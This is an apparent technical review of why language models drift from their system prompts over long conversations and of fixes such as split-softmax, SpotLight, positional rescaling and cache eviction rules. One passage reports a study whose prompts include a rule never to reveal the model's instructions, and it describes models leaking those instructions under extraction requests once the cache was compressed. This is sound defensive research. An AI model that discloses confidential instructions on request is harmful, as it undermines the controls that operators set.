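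Longer tests with fixed user messages also show models returning toward their default behavior. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The models lost their assigned persona's knowledge and style, and their answers to a personality questionnaire moved toward those of the same model without a persona. None of the dialogues exceeded the models' context windows. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) replayed 100 scripts of 100 user turns each to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They told the models to be sarcastic or emotionally cold, and both styles regressed toward the default. They gave the models only a sliding window of the conversation, so the amount of competing text did not keep growing for all 100 turns.

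The 26% average fall that Canaverde and colleagues found over 50 turns covers eleven models, ten of them open-weight and several of those small. The best model overall, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% on a single rule. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the team kept only the recent part, so some models may no longer have had the rule in their input. Average accuracy fell further with three rules, by 38% when the user gave them all at the start and by 63% when the user added them one at a time.

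In another version of their test, the user replaced the rule with a new one every ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41. Uniform dilution cannot explain this, because it would give a new rule at turn 41 the same tiny share of attention as an equally long rule from turn 1. A long context alone evidently does not stop a model from following an instruction. Accuracy seems to depend on how much text has come since the instruction, although it often fell faster after a replacement than at the start.

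Drifting models can usually still repeat the rule they are breaking. After each failure, Zhu and Yuan asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, to restate its rule. Models succeeded in 88.6% of cases, or 84.4% excluding Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) describes the same pattern in six-turn sessions spent developing an idea. This pattern is compatible with the attention hypothesis, because the rule's keys and values stay in the cache, and a question about the rule produces queries that match them well, while a request for a recipe may not.

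## Split-softmax: giving the system prompt a larger share of attention

Li and colleagues proposed split-softmax as a remedy for drift. It applies the same formula in every head of every layer, and a single number sets its strength. It needs no retraining or search for suitable heads.

### The calculation

Like PASTA, split-softmax adjusts a head's attention weights $a_i$ after the softmax. It replaces the system prompt's share of the attention, $\pi$, with $\pi^k$, which is larger than $\pi$ when $k$ is between 0 and 1. Lowering $k$ increases the share, from no change at $k = 1$ to all of the attention at $k = 0$.

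To reach the new share, the method multiplies every weight on the prompt by one factor and every other weight by another:

$$a_i' = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\, a_i & \text{if token } i \text{ is in the system prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\, a_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The old weights add up to $\pi$ on the prompt and $1-\pi$ elsewhere, so the new ones still sum to one:

$$\frac{\pi^k}{\pi}\cdot \pi + \frac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\cdot(1-\pi) = \pi^k + 1 - \pi^k = 1$$

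As with PASTA, the ratios within each group stay the same, which Li and colleagues see as a way to disturb the attention mechanism as little as possible. They don't derive the power and say only that it seems to work in practice.

With $k = 0.5$, the system prompt's new share of attention is the square root of its old share. In the running example, the share rises from 5% to 22.4%. The method multiplies the prompt's attention weights by 4.47 and all the others by 0.82.

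Li and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal but publish no timings. Unlike most steering methods, split-softmax could probably keep the fast fused kernels, because a head's steered output is just a new mixture of two averages:

$$\text{output} = \pi^k\, \bar{v}_{\text{prompt}} + (1-\pi^k)\, \bar{v}_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $\bar{v}_{\text{prompt}}$ is the weighted average of the prompt's value vectors, and $\bar{v}_{\text{rest}}$ is the weighted average of all the others. A fused kernel can process the two parts of the context separately and return each average along with its softmax total. Those totals determine $\pi$, so the individual attention weights aren't needed.

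### A stronger push where the share is low

Multiplying the prompt's weights by 4.47 and the rest by 0.82 raises the ratio between them by a factor of 5.47. Adding $\ln 5.47$, or about 1.70, to the prompt's logits would have the same effect. The size of this equivalent bias depends on the prompt's original share of attention, $\pi$. For $k = 0.5$, the ratio grows by a factor of $1 + 1/\sqrt{\pi}$, which is large when the share is small. If the prompt starts with 20% of a head's attention, its share rises to 44.7%. Its weights grow by a factor of 2.24, the others shrink to 0.69 of their old size, and the equivalent bias is only 1.17.

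The last column of this table shows what a constant bias of 1.70 would do in the same heads.

| Share before | Share after split-softmax, $k = 0.5$ | Equivalent bias | Share after a constant bias of 1.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.1% | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 5% | 22.4% | 1.70 | 22.4% |
| 20% | 44.7% | 1.17 | 57.8% |
| 50% | 70.7% | 0.88 | 84.5% |

Split-softmax suits long conversations because the strength of its push varies. Early on, when the system prompt still has a good share of the attention, it leaves more room for the user's message than a constant bias would, and later it pushes harder. If the competing text grows tenfold, the prompt's steered share in the running example falls only to about a third of its former value, from 22.4% to roughly 7%.

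Split-softmax slows dilution but doesn't stop it. The formula contains no minimum share for the system prompt, although Leins and colleagues describe the method as preserving a guaranteed one. At $k = 0.5$, a head whose share has fallen to 0.01% gets back to only 1%. For a small share $\pi$, the equivalent bias is about $(1-k)\ln(1/\pi)$. Under uniform attention, the share shrinks as $1/t$, so the bias grows with the logarithm of the context length $t$, but at only $1-k$ times the rate needed to hold the share steady, or half that rate at $k = 0.5$.

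Split-softmax preserves the ratios of attention within the prompt, which can also waste some of its effect. Many heads put a large weight on the first token of the context regardless of its content, a pattern called an attention sink. Xiang notes that sinks absorb attention without carrying information. The formula of Li and colleagues counts the system prompt from token 1, so it scales up the sink by the same factor as the instruction's words. Suppose a head gives the system prompt 5% of its attention, with four of those five percentage points on the first token. Split-softmax with $k = 0.5$ raises the prompt's share to 22.4%, but about 18 points go to the sink and the instruction gets 4.5.

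### Repetition and classifier-free guidance

Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two methods that do not modify attention. The simpler one repeats the system prompt, hidden from the user, before the user's messages. Its strength is set by $p$, the probability of repeating the prompt before each message. At $p = 1$ the prompt comes before every message, and at $p = 0.5$ it comes before about half of them.

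The other baseline, classifier-free guidance, came from image generation, where it makes a picture match its description more closely. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to text. Like Tian and Zhang's later method for code, guidance runs the model twice for each new token, with and without the system prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

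$$\log \hat{p}(w) = \log p_{\text{without}}(w) + \gamma\,\bigl(\log p_{\text{with}}(w) - \log p_{\text{without}}(w)\bigr)$$

Here $w$ is a candidate next token and $\gamma$ is the guidance strength. A strength of 1 gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and a higher strength favours the tokens that the prompt made more likely. The probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one.

Guidance amplifies whatever effect the prompt still has, so it helps less when that effect has faded. Suppose that the next token must be either "Bonjour" or "Hello", and that an instruction to reply in French raises the probability of "Bonjour" from 10% to 60%. Guidance with a strength of 2 raises it to 95%. If the instruction has lost most of its influence and raises the probability only from 10% to 15%, the same guidance raises it to 22%.

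Each run needs its own KV cache, and the computation nearly doubles. Sanchez and colleagues therefore compared guided models with unguided models twice their size. They found no significant difference on five of nine standard tasks, and each group did better on two of the other four.

They also tested guidance on system prompts, using GPT4All-J, a small chat model from 2023. The second run used the model's default system prompt instead of no system prompt, so that guidance would stress only what the new prompt had changed, such as a request for a "sad" response. Volunteers compared guided and unguided replies without knowing which was which. At a strength of 3, they judged that the guided reply followed the system prompt better 75% of the time and found the two about equally relevant to the user's question. Relevance began to decline at a strength of 4. The 611 votes were spread over six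 strengths, so each figure is based on roughly a hundred votes, all about single replies.

On other tasks, performance fell at much lower guidance strengths. The smallest code-writing model in the study solved 11.0% of programming problems on the first attempt without guidance and 11.8% at strength 1.1, but only 8.6% at strength 2. Its replies also became less varied. Given 100 attempts at each problem, it solved 22.0% without guidance and 17.6% at strength 2.

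### The comparison on LLaMA2-70B-chat

To compare the three methods fairly, Li and colleagues had to measure adherence at equal levels of side effects. They took one system prompt from each of the benchmark's five categories, which gives 20 ordered pairs of agent and simulated user, and ran conversations of 16 turns, or eight rounds, with LLaMA2-70B-chat. They applied each method only to the agent and averaged its adherence over the rounds. To measure side effects, they interrupted the conversation at the fourth turn with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and recorded how far accuracy fell below the unmodified agent's. They repeated this with each method at many strengths to get a curve of adherence against lost accuracy for each one.

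For every method, more adherence to the system prompt meant a lower exam score. For any given drop in score, split-softmax achieved at least as much adherence as the baselines. It roughly matched repetition at small drops, without the extra text, and did better at larger ones.

When each method was set to lower the MMLU score by about 0.5 (presumably half a percentage point), guidance did very well in the first round and then lost its advantage. Fading influence, as in the "Bonjour" example, would explain this. The pattern also fits the favourable results that Sanchez and colleagues got from single replies. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation but worse late in it.

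A simple calculation reproduces that crossover. Suppose a head attends uniformly, the system prompt has 100 tokens and each round adds 400 tokens of conversation. If the prompt is repeated every round, its copies together always hold 20% of the attention. A single copy holds 20% in the first round and 3% by the eighth, and split-softmax with $k = 0.5$ raises these shares to 45% and 17%. In the sixth round, both methods give the prompt 20%. Real heads do not attend uniformly, so the exact round means little, but repetition should overtake split-softmax at any $k$ above zero if the conversation goes on long enough.

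In exchange, repetition uses more of the context window. In the same example, eight copies of the prompt take up 800 tokens, about a fifth of what LLaMA2 can read at once. Li and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, but some of their own prompts are as short as "Always reply in French", and eight copies of that would use about 1% of the window.

### Doubts about the comparison

The comparison covers one old model and five instructions. Each instruction is the one under test in four of the twenty pairs, so a single prompt that responds unusually well to one method could shift the whole curve. Li and colleagues kept the set small to save computation.

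MMLU is also an awkward measure of split-softmax's side effects. Its questions need only a single letter for an answer, so it would largely miss over-focus in ordinary conversation. Some of the lost accuracy may come from grading rather than lost ability, since an agent that sticks more firmly to its character or answer format may give replies that are harder to mark.

Half a point is also a small difference to calibrate on. Even on the full test set of roughly 14,000 questions, an accuracy near 69% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, although comparing the same questions with and without the intervention reduces the noise.

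The timing of the exam also matters. Li and colleagues matched the drop in exam scores at the fourth turn, but the effects of both repetition and split-softmax change as the conversation continues. Copies of the prompt accumulate, and split-softmax intervenes more strongly as the prompt's share of attention falls. Two settings that lower scores equally at turn 4 may lower them by quite different amounts at turn 16, where repetition seemed to do better. A second exam near the end of the conversation would have shown whether they do.

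### Later uses

Split-softmax changes every head, and it most strongly affects those that attend least to the prompt. Some of these heads probably serve a useful purpose by attending elsewhere. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, used the formula in a way that tests this. They gave Llama 3.2 3B a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and applied split-softmax to that document instead of a system prompt. They also varied how many heads they changed, choosing them by ranking the model's 672 heads by how much each attended to the right document while answering.

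The model answered 59% of the questions correctly without help. Changing the top 20 heads with an exponent of 0.1 raised this to 91.6%, above the 84.7% it scored when given only the right document. Changing more heads lowered accuracy, which fell below the original 59% with 600 heads. An exponent of 0.1 is very strong, since it raises a head's share of attention from 0.1% to 50%, and steering too many heads had also hurt PASTA. Changing fewer than 20 randomly chosen heads, with a milder exponent of 0.3, gained less than 0.3%.

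This suggests that Li and colleagues could have got more adherence with the same side effects by choosing which attention heads to modify. Ranking the heads takes far less compute than PASTA's profiling, because it needs only ordinary runs of the model and no steering trials. But finding a fact in a document is a different task from keeping up a persona, and the best 20 heads for one may not suit the other. Zhu and colleagues also had to tell the method which document was correct. When they replaced that knowledge with learned adjustments to the keys and queries, accuracy peaked at 67.1%. This problem does not arise with a system prompt, because its position is always known.

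*HIPO* comes closest to replicating the split-softmax experiments, and its results are discouraging. The paper is mainly about a training method, but it includes split-softmax as a baseline on five small models from 2024 and 2025. Each of its 200 test items pairs a system prompt with one user request, and the two conflict in about half of the items. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1, once for compliance with the system prompt and once for usefulness to the user. The table shows each score without and with split-softmax.

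| Model | Compliance, conflicting | Usefulness, conflicting | Compliance, compatible | Usefulness, compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.56 → 0.57 | 0.26 → 0.21 | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.27 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.64 → 0.65 | 0.32 → 0.31 | 0.68 → 0.66 | 0.39 → 0.39 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 → 0.61 | 0.27 → 0.30 | 0.67 → 0.64 | 0.37 → 0.36 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.58 → 0.52 | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.64 → 0.63 | 0.43 → 0.49 |
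| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 → 0.62 | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.67 → 0.64 | 0.39 → 0.46 |

Compliance never rose by more than 0.01, and most of the scores have a margin of error of about 0.04. Usefulness moved more, but in both directions. For the smallest Qwen model the loss of usefulness looks real, since two further judges, Claude and Qwen-Plus, also saw a drop of about 0.07. (The table of judges lists GPT-4o's two scores for split-softmax as identical to the main judge's to three decimals, which looks like a copying error.)

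These results are weak evidence about long conversations. The paper does not give the exponent, so the setting may have been mild. The prompts also lacked the problem that split-softmax is meant to fix, which is too little attention on the system prompt. Just before the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model began its reply, the system prompt held 82% of the attention, averaged over the heads that attend furthest back. With $k = 0.5$, that would rise only to 91%. If a model still ignores a system prompt that gets this much attention, the cause must be something other than low attention, and a conflict between two instructions is an obvious candidate.

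Tests on recent models give better support for repetition. In the student role-play of Leins and colleagues, repeating the whole persona three times slowed the loss of symptoms by 35%, and a two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22%. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply, which avoids most of the context use that Li and colleagues objected to. Sending reminders only when the persona had visibly slipped gave no clear advantage over a fixed schedule.

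A more elaborate version worked much better, slowing the decline by 87%. A second model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote a short correction for the next reply, such as an instruction to seem more distracted. This version depended on the judge models' ratings throughout the conversation. Leins and colleagues did not test split-softmax alongside these reminders. They could not have done so on two of their four models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, because the companies that own them don't give outsiders access to the attention weights.

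## 2023 to 2025: changing positions and what stays in the cache

PASTA and split-softmax give extra weight to a chosen span of text. Other researchers in the same years worked on the position numbers a model assigns to its tokens and on which tokens stay in the KV cache, both of which affect how much influence an early token has. Most of them wanted models to find facts in long documents, and their methods sometimes weaken a system prompt's influence.

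### Distance and the pull of both ends

Rotary encoding splits each query and key vector into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat sheet. It turns every arrow by an angle equal to the token's position times a fixed speed $\theta_j$, which differs from pair to pair. When a query and a key sit $d$ tokens apart, pair $j$ then contributes

$$|q_j|\,|k_j|\cos(\phi_j + d\,\theta_j)$$

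to their dot product, where $|q_j|$ and $|k_j|$ are the arrows' lengths and $\phi_j$ is the angle between them before the turn.

*RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) notes that rotary encoding, which most current models still use, can make attention decline on average with distance. It treats each query and key as a set of arrows and rotates them according to token position. In the usual setup, the fastest arrows make a full turn every six or seven tokens and the slowest take about 60,000. If a query and a key match well, their arrows all start out aligned. Every pair adds to the logit when the tokens are close together, but as the distance grows, the faster pairs fall out of alignment and their contributions roughly cancel out.

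The decline may not be steep in every head. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, found that Google's Gemma 7B relies mostly on the slowest pairs, which they suspect carry meaning. After 5,000 tokens the slowest arrow has turned by only half a radian, so an aligned pair has lost 12% of its contribution. A head that matches tokens by meaning can therefore attend to a distant instruction.

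The first tokens in a context have an advantage because they feed into the vectors of everything that follows, and the effect builds up from layer to layer. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that this favours early positions in deep networks, while rotary encoding has the opposite effect. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) derive from these effects how influence varies with position. The resulting curve is often U-shaped, with the most influence at the two ends of the context.

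Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) provided the classic evidence for the U shape in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was highest when the passage was at the start or end. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20%, and at worst it fell below the 56.1% that the model scored with no passages.

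A system prompt may lose the advantage of coming first when the input is very long. *HELMET* (2024), a long-context benchmark, found that with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models were generally biased toward the most recent text and often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start.

The other doubt is which tokens at the start benefit. In a small test on Qwen2.5-3B, Garcia (2026) found in *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* that the first token took about 75% of the attention on the opening stretch. Other tokens near the edges of the prompt got only about 0.41 times what uniform attention would give them. The distance from the instruction to the current token also grows with every word of the conversation, which adds to dilution.

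### Shrinking distances, head by head

If distance weakens attention, one remedy is to shrink the distances given to the model. *Found in the Middle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this with Ms-PoE (multi-scale positional encoding), which divides each position $m$ by $r$. A distance of 3,000 tokens becomes 2,500 when $r = 1.2$ and about 1,667 when $r = 1.8$.

The ratio differs between heads because rescaling also does harm. It produces fractional positions that the model never met in training. The method therefore disturbs the useful heads least. While the model reads the prompt, it measures what fraction of tokens receive at least three times the average weight in each head. Heads with a high fraction tend to find relevant text wherever it is. The method sorts the $n$ heads of a layer by this score, highest first, and gives head $i$ the ratio

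$$r_i = 1.2 + 0.6\,\frac{i-1}{n-1}$$

The ratios then stay fixed while the model generates text. On seven long-document tasks, average scores rose by 0.6 to 3.8 points across six models, without retraining and with almost no extra computation.

Accuracy depends heavily on the range of ratios. On a version of the Wikipedia test with ten passages, the original range raised Vicuna-7B's average accuracy from 62.1% to 65.3%. Widening the range to 0.8–2.2 lowered the average to 60.2%, and accuracy with the answer at the start, where a system prompt would be, fell from 64.0% to 53.5%. Assigning the original ratios to heads at random also made the model perform slightly worse than leaving it unchanged.

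Ms-PoE shrinks the distance to the system prompt, but it also shrinks the distance to competing text, and the distance to the system prompt still grows as the conversation continues. Its evaluation covers summarization, document questions and fact retrieval, but not whether a model keeps following instructions over a conversation. Later work trains models to use position gaps or role markers, or scales the softmax according to the context length.

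### Subtracting the bias

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle* (the same title, but a different paper), left the position numbers alone and corrected the attention weights. They assumed that the average attention on a document is a sum of two parts, its relevance and a bias that depends only on its place in the prompt:

$$\text{attention}(\text{doc}, k) = \text{relevance}(\text{doc}) + \text{bias}(k)$$

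The method measures the bias at place $k$ by putting a meaningless dummy document there and recording how much attention it gets. Subtracting this from the real document's attention leaves the document's relevance, up to a constant. Suppose the first document gets 0.30 and the tenth gets 0.12, while a dummy gets 0.28 and 0.05 in the same places. The differences are 0.02 and 0.07, so the tenth document is more relevant. The method then passes these differences through a softmax and rescales the attention weights inside each document to match, keeping the total attention across all documents unchanged.

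The correction worked well on the task it was designed for. When the right document was in the middle of a list of 20, Vicuna-7B's raw attention ranked it in the top three 21% of the time, and the corrected attention did so 68% of the time. Answer accuracy rose by 6 to 15 points when the right document was in the middle. The correction requires roughly one extra run of the model per document.

Hsieh and colleagues tested only document questions, and they warn that the bias may sometimes be useful. It is probably useful for system prompts. "Always reply in French" has little to do with a question about recipes, so if the method handled the system prompt like a document, it would probably classify the instruction as irrelevant and reduce attention to it.

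### Scaling one entry of the hidden state

The vectors that pass between layers also contain information about position. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel* by having Mistral 7B look up one value in a list of 50 key-value pairs. In layers 2 to 8, they stopped the target pair's tokens from attending to anything before them, as if the pair came first. Although they left layers 15 to 20 unchanged, attention there to a target in the middle of the list rose almost to the level for a target at the start.

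They then looked for single entries of the vector, called channels, that rise or fall steadily with position. Their search averages the model's vectors over 2,000 random strings, keeps the ten smoothest candidates and picks the one that works best on 100 retrieval examples. The search takes about ten minutes. The method multiplies the chosen channel by 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1 before computing the queries and keys. It does this only in middle layers and only for attention from the last token, because broader changes made the output unstable. The method works with FlashAttention and adds little delay.

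The team compared this with Ms-PoE on a harder lookup task with 140 pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent, first with the target at the start of the list and then averaged over five positions.

| Model | Start: unmodified | Start: Ms-PoE | Start: channel scaling | Average: unmodified | Average: Ms-PoE | Average: channel scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 77.6 | 95.0 | 63.6 | 55.6 | 57.6 | 63.8 |
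| Llama 2 13B | 74.2 | 87.8 | 41.2 | 71.0 | 56.7 | 53.9 |
| Vicuna 7B 16K | 98.4 | 97.4 | 95.4 | 20.0 | 32.3 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.6 | 94.2 | 95.0 | 94.2 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 98.6 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 82.3 | 0.0 | 97.5 |

Ms-PoE failed completely on Gemma and cut Qwen1.5 7B's average from 79.6% to 2.2%. Channel scaling was safer and barely changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam (60.31 to 60.38 for Mistral). But it helps models use the middle of the context by taking attention from the start, and it lowered accuracy on information at the start in all five of these models, by 33 points in Llama 2 13B.

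A system prompt needs the reverse, which is more attention to the start of the context. A factor above 1 did shift attention that way in Vicuna 7B, but Yu and colleagues did not try this on instructions. They tested retrieval, long-document tasks and general ability, and did not measure whether the model keeps following instructions over successive turns. They also note that newer models such as Qwen2.5 solve these retrieval tests almost perfectly, which leaves less room for the methods to improve results.

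### Attention sinks and StreamingLLM

A long conversation eventually fills the cache. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that keeping only the most recent tokens destroys the model's fluency as soon as the first tokens drop out. The cause is the attention sink on the first token. A head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its attention somewhere, and the first tokens are visible from every later position. In most layers of Llama 2 7B, the 4,096th token often gave the first token over half of its attention. Deleting a sink that holds half the weight doubles every other weight.

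Keeping the first four tokens in the cache is enough to prevent the collapse. On a 65,000-token book, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four and the latest 1,020. Replacing those four with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

StreamingLLM, the resulting method, keeps the first four tokens and a moving window of recent ones. It also renumbers the positions so that they have no gap. In the paper's example, tokens 4 and 5 have left the cache and the model is working on token 9:

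| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token's place in the text | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Position the model uses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Token 3 is now four positions from the current token instead of six. This works because the cache stores keys before rotation and rotates them at each step. Models stayed fluent over 4 million tokens and generated each token up to 22 times as fast as they did when recomputing the whole window at every step, the only alternative of similar quality.

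Fluency says nothing about whether the instruction survives. A 100-token system prompt loses 96 of its tokens once the window has moved past it, and the four that remain may be no more than formatting. Some influence could linger, because recent tokens in the cache attended to the prompt while it was there and earlier replies still serve as examples. Direct recall, however, stops abruptly. Xiao and colleagues asked a Llama 2 7B model with a 32,000-token window about lines it had read earlier in a stream, and got these accuracies in percent:

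| Tokens between answer and question | Cache of 2,048 | Cache of 4,096 | Cache of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 85.8 | 84.6 | 77.7 |
| 1,840 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 73.8 |
| 2,300 | 0 | 61.6 | 40.5 |
| 4,600 | 0 | 0 | 46.9 |
| 13,800 | 0 | 0 | 28.5 |
| 18,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping more of the opening text solves this part of the problem. On questions about long stories, Llama 2 7B scored 11.6 with four opening tokens and 3,496 recent ones, and 18.2 with 1,750 of each. Cutting out the middle of the input instead gave a score of 18.7.

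A developer could use the same design to keep a whole system prompt in the cache. This would limit the prompt's distance from the current token and the amount of text competing with it for attention. Under uniform attention, a 100-token prompt with a 1,000-token window would receive 9% of the attention for as long as the conversation lasted, but the model would lose access to all other text older than the window. This may not fully prevent drift, since the personas tested by Reani and colleagues drifted even with a sliding window. Xiao and colleagues tested fluency and streams of unrelated questions, with no persona or standing rule.

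### Eviction rules that lose instructions

Other methods are more selective about which tokens they drop, or evict, from the cache. Companies that serve chatbots have a strong reason to use them, because the cache often takes up more memory than the model itself, even when only a few users are active at once, according to *Tangram* (2026), a paper on serving multi-turn conversations.

The eviction rule H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far. SnapKV keeps the earlier tokens that receive the most attention from the last few tokens of the prompt. Discarding the rest can greatly reduce performance, even on ordinary tasks. In *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026), SnapKV lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a long-context benchmark from 80.2% to 56.8% when it kept a quarter of the cache, and to 41.2% when it kept a tenth. The paper's own method scored 73.8% and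 61.2% at the same cache sizes. At a quarter of the cache, SnapKV made the model 1.24 times faster and saved 0.7 of 21.8 gigabytes of memory.

An average score can hide the loss of a single rule. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) studied this with two-part system prompts. The first part told the model never to reveal its instructions, and the second gave it a checkable task rule. They compressed only the system prompt, using five eviction methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They then either made an ordinary request or asked the model to repeat its instructions.

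The models kept following the task rule even when most of the prompt's cache was gone, but they soon began to reveal their instructions. Leakage rose with compression and then fell, because the models lost the text they would have leaked. When the team swapped the two parts, the models became worse at following the task rule instead.

The cause was mostly uneven eviction. If a 60-token secrecy rule is followed by a 140-token task rule and the cache has room for 100 tokens, StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and the last 96. It therefore retains 4 of the secrecy rule's 60 tokens and 96 of the task rule's 140. H2O and SnapKV also favoured the later instruction, which Chen and colleagues attribute to tokens attending mostly to their neighbours. A method that drops keys based on the length of their vectors evicted both instructions almost equally, but it chose the wrong tokens and still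 did badly on both tests.

They tried two repairs that leave the total amount of compression unchanged. Whitelisting forbids the eviction of chosen words, here the core of the secrecy rule. Fair eviction gives each instruction a budget in proportion to its length,

$$b_X = b\,\frac{n_X}{n}$$

where $b$ is the total number of tokens to keep, $n_X$ is the instruction's length and $n$ is the prompt's. In the example, the secrecy rule would keep 30 tokens and the task rule 70.

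The team scored each repair by averaging the gain in following the task rule and the drop in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With 40% to 70% of the prompt's cache removed, fair eviction improved StreamingLLM on Llama 3 by 0.22 and whitelisting improved it by 0.20. The gains for SnapKV were about 0.05. Fair eviction improved H2O by 0.006, within the margin of error. Text generation speed changed by at most 7%.

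Of the studies of position and caching, only the one by Chen and colleagues measured how well models followed instructions, and it tested only single replies. A server would reuse the compressed prompt at every turn, so a rule lost at the start would stay lost. Both repairs also require someone to mark where each instruction begins and ends.

Eviction during a conversation could be worse. H2O and similar rules delete tokens that receive little attention, so they may delete an instruction whose share of attention has decayed. The model then can't recover the instruction, even if a later question refers to it. Garcia's measurements also suggest this risk, because a rule that ranks tokens by attention would keep the attention sink and drop the words after it.

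Garcia tested seven eviction rules that shrink the cache and keep it small while the model answers a question about a document. On Qwen2.5-3B, none of the four rules in the main comparison scored above 0.038, compared with 0.315 without eviction. Reserving 10% of the cache for the start of the prompt and 10% for the end restored seven models to between 69% and 90% of their normal scores, with 13% of the tokens kept. With this protection, the choice of eviction rule made little difference.

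That guard would not reliably protect a system prompt. In Garcia's 256-token cache, it covers the first 26 tokens, about a quarter of a 100-token prompt. *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026) instead bounds how often compression makes a reply worse than with the full cache. This would protect a system prompt only if the developer counted a reply that breaks an instruction as worse.

Exempting the whole system prompt from eviction is simpler and takes little memory when the prompt is short. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 100 tokens take up about 50 megabytes, or 2.4% of a full cache. Server operators have more reason to compress prompts of several thousand tokens, which are also more likely to contain many separate rules.

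## 2025: boosting instructions in every head

PASTA needed thousands of trial runs to choose its heads. In 2025, two teams skipped this search and boosted the instruction in every head of every layer. Their methods, SpotLight and InstABoost, both add to the instruction's attention logits and need no retraining. SpotLight sets a target for the instruction's share of attention and calculates how much to add in each head, while InstABoost adds the same amount in every head. The teams disagree about which approach is more likely to make the model focus too much on the instruction.

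### SpotLight's target share

Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, start from the share $\pi$ that the instruction already receives. SpotLight measures it in every head for each token the model processes and compares it with a target $\tau$. A head at or above the target stays as it is. In a head below the target, SpotLight adds

$$B = \ln\frac{\tau}{\pi}$$

to the logits of the instruction's tokens and computes the softmax again.

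With a target of 10%, the bias in the running case is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, which doubles the instruction's unnormalised weight from 0.05 to 0.10. The other tokens keep their 0.95, so the total grows to 1.05 and the instruction ends up with 9.5%. In general, the new share is

$$\pi' = \frac{\tau}{1 + \tau - \pi}$$

Venkateswaran and Contractor used this formula to prove that the share of a boosted head's attention on the instructions always ends up between $\tau/(1+\tau)$ and $\tau$, or between 9.1% and 10% for a 10% target.

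Unlike split-softmax, SpotLight therefore guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention however long the conversation gets. If the competing text in the running example grows tenfold, the instruction's natural share falls to about 0.5%, but SpotLight still raises it to 9.1%.

To meet its guarantee, SpotLight has to boost attention to the instruction very strongly in some heads. A head that gives the instruction 0.1% of its attention gets a multiplier of 100, as strong as PASTA's. Some of these heads probably serve other purposes, such as tracking names in the user's question. Others may be idle, with nearly all their attention on the first token, and SpotLight makes them pass on information from the instruction too.

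One demonstration used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The prompt contained instructions to use the word "blue" and not to discuss investments, followed by a question about investments. Without steering, the model discussed Bitcoin and Ethereum. It obeyed both rules with a 10% target, but its reply became incoherent when the target was extreme.

### Five turns with the rules given once

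To test longer conversations, Venkateswaran and Contractor built a multi-turn version of IFEval, a standard set of prompts with rules that a program can check. It has 300 conversations, each with five rules at the start and five unrelated requests. The model's own replies stay in the context.

In one conversation, the rules ban commas and the words "community" and "funny". Each reply must also be under 150 words, have fewer than 20 words in capitals and be enclosed in double quotation marks. The user then asks for a way to compare laptops, some song lyrics, a story, a blog post in the form of a funny riddle and a fact about Arctic weather.

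Over the five turns, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% without steering and 9.3% with SpotLight at a 10% target. For IBM's Granite 3.1 8B, the drop shrank from 22.1% to 6.3%. In the last turn, accuracy was 25.7% higher on average with SpotLight than without it.

About half of the decline remained, even though every head gave the rules at least 9.1% of its attention throughout. Dilution may explain some of what remained, because a head that starts at 40% can still fall a long way before it reaches 9.1%. But some of it probably has other causes. Later requests may be harder to fulfil within the rules, and any reply that breaks a rule stays in the context as a bad example.

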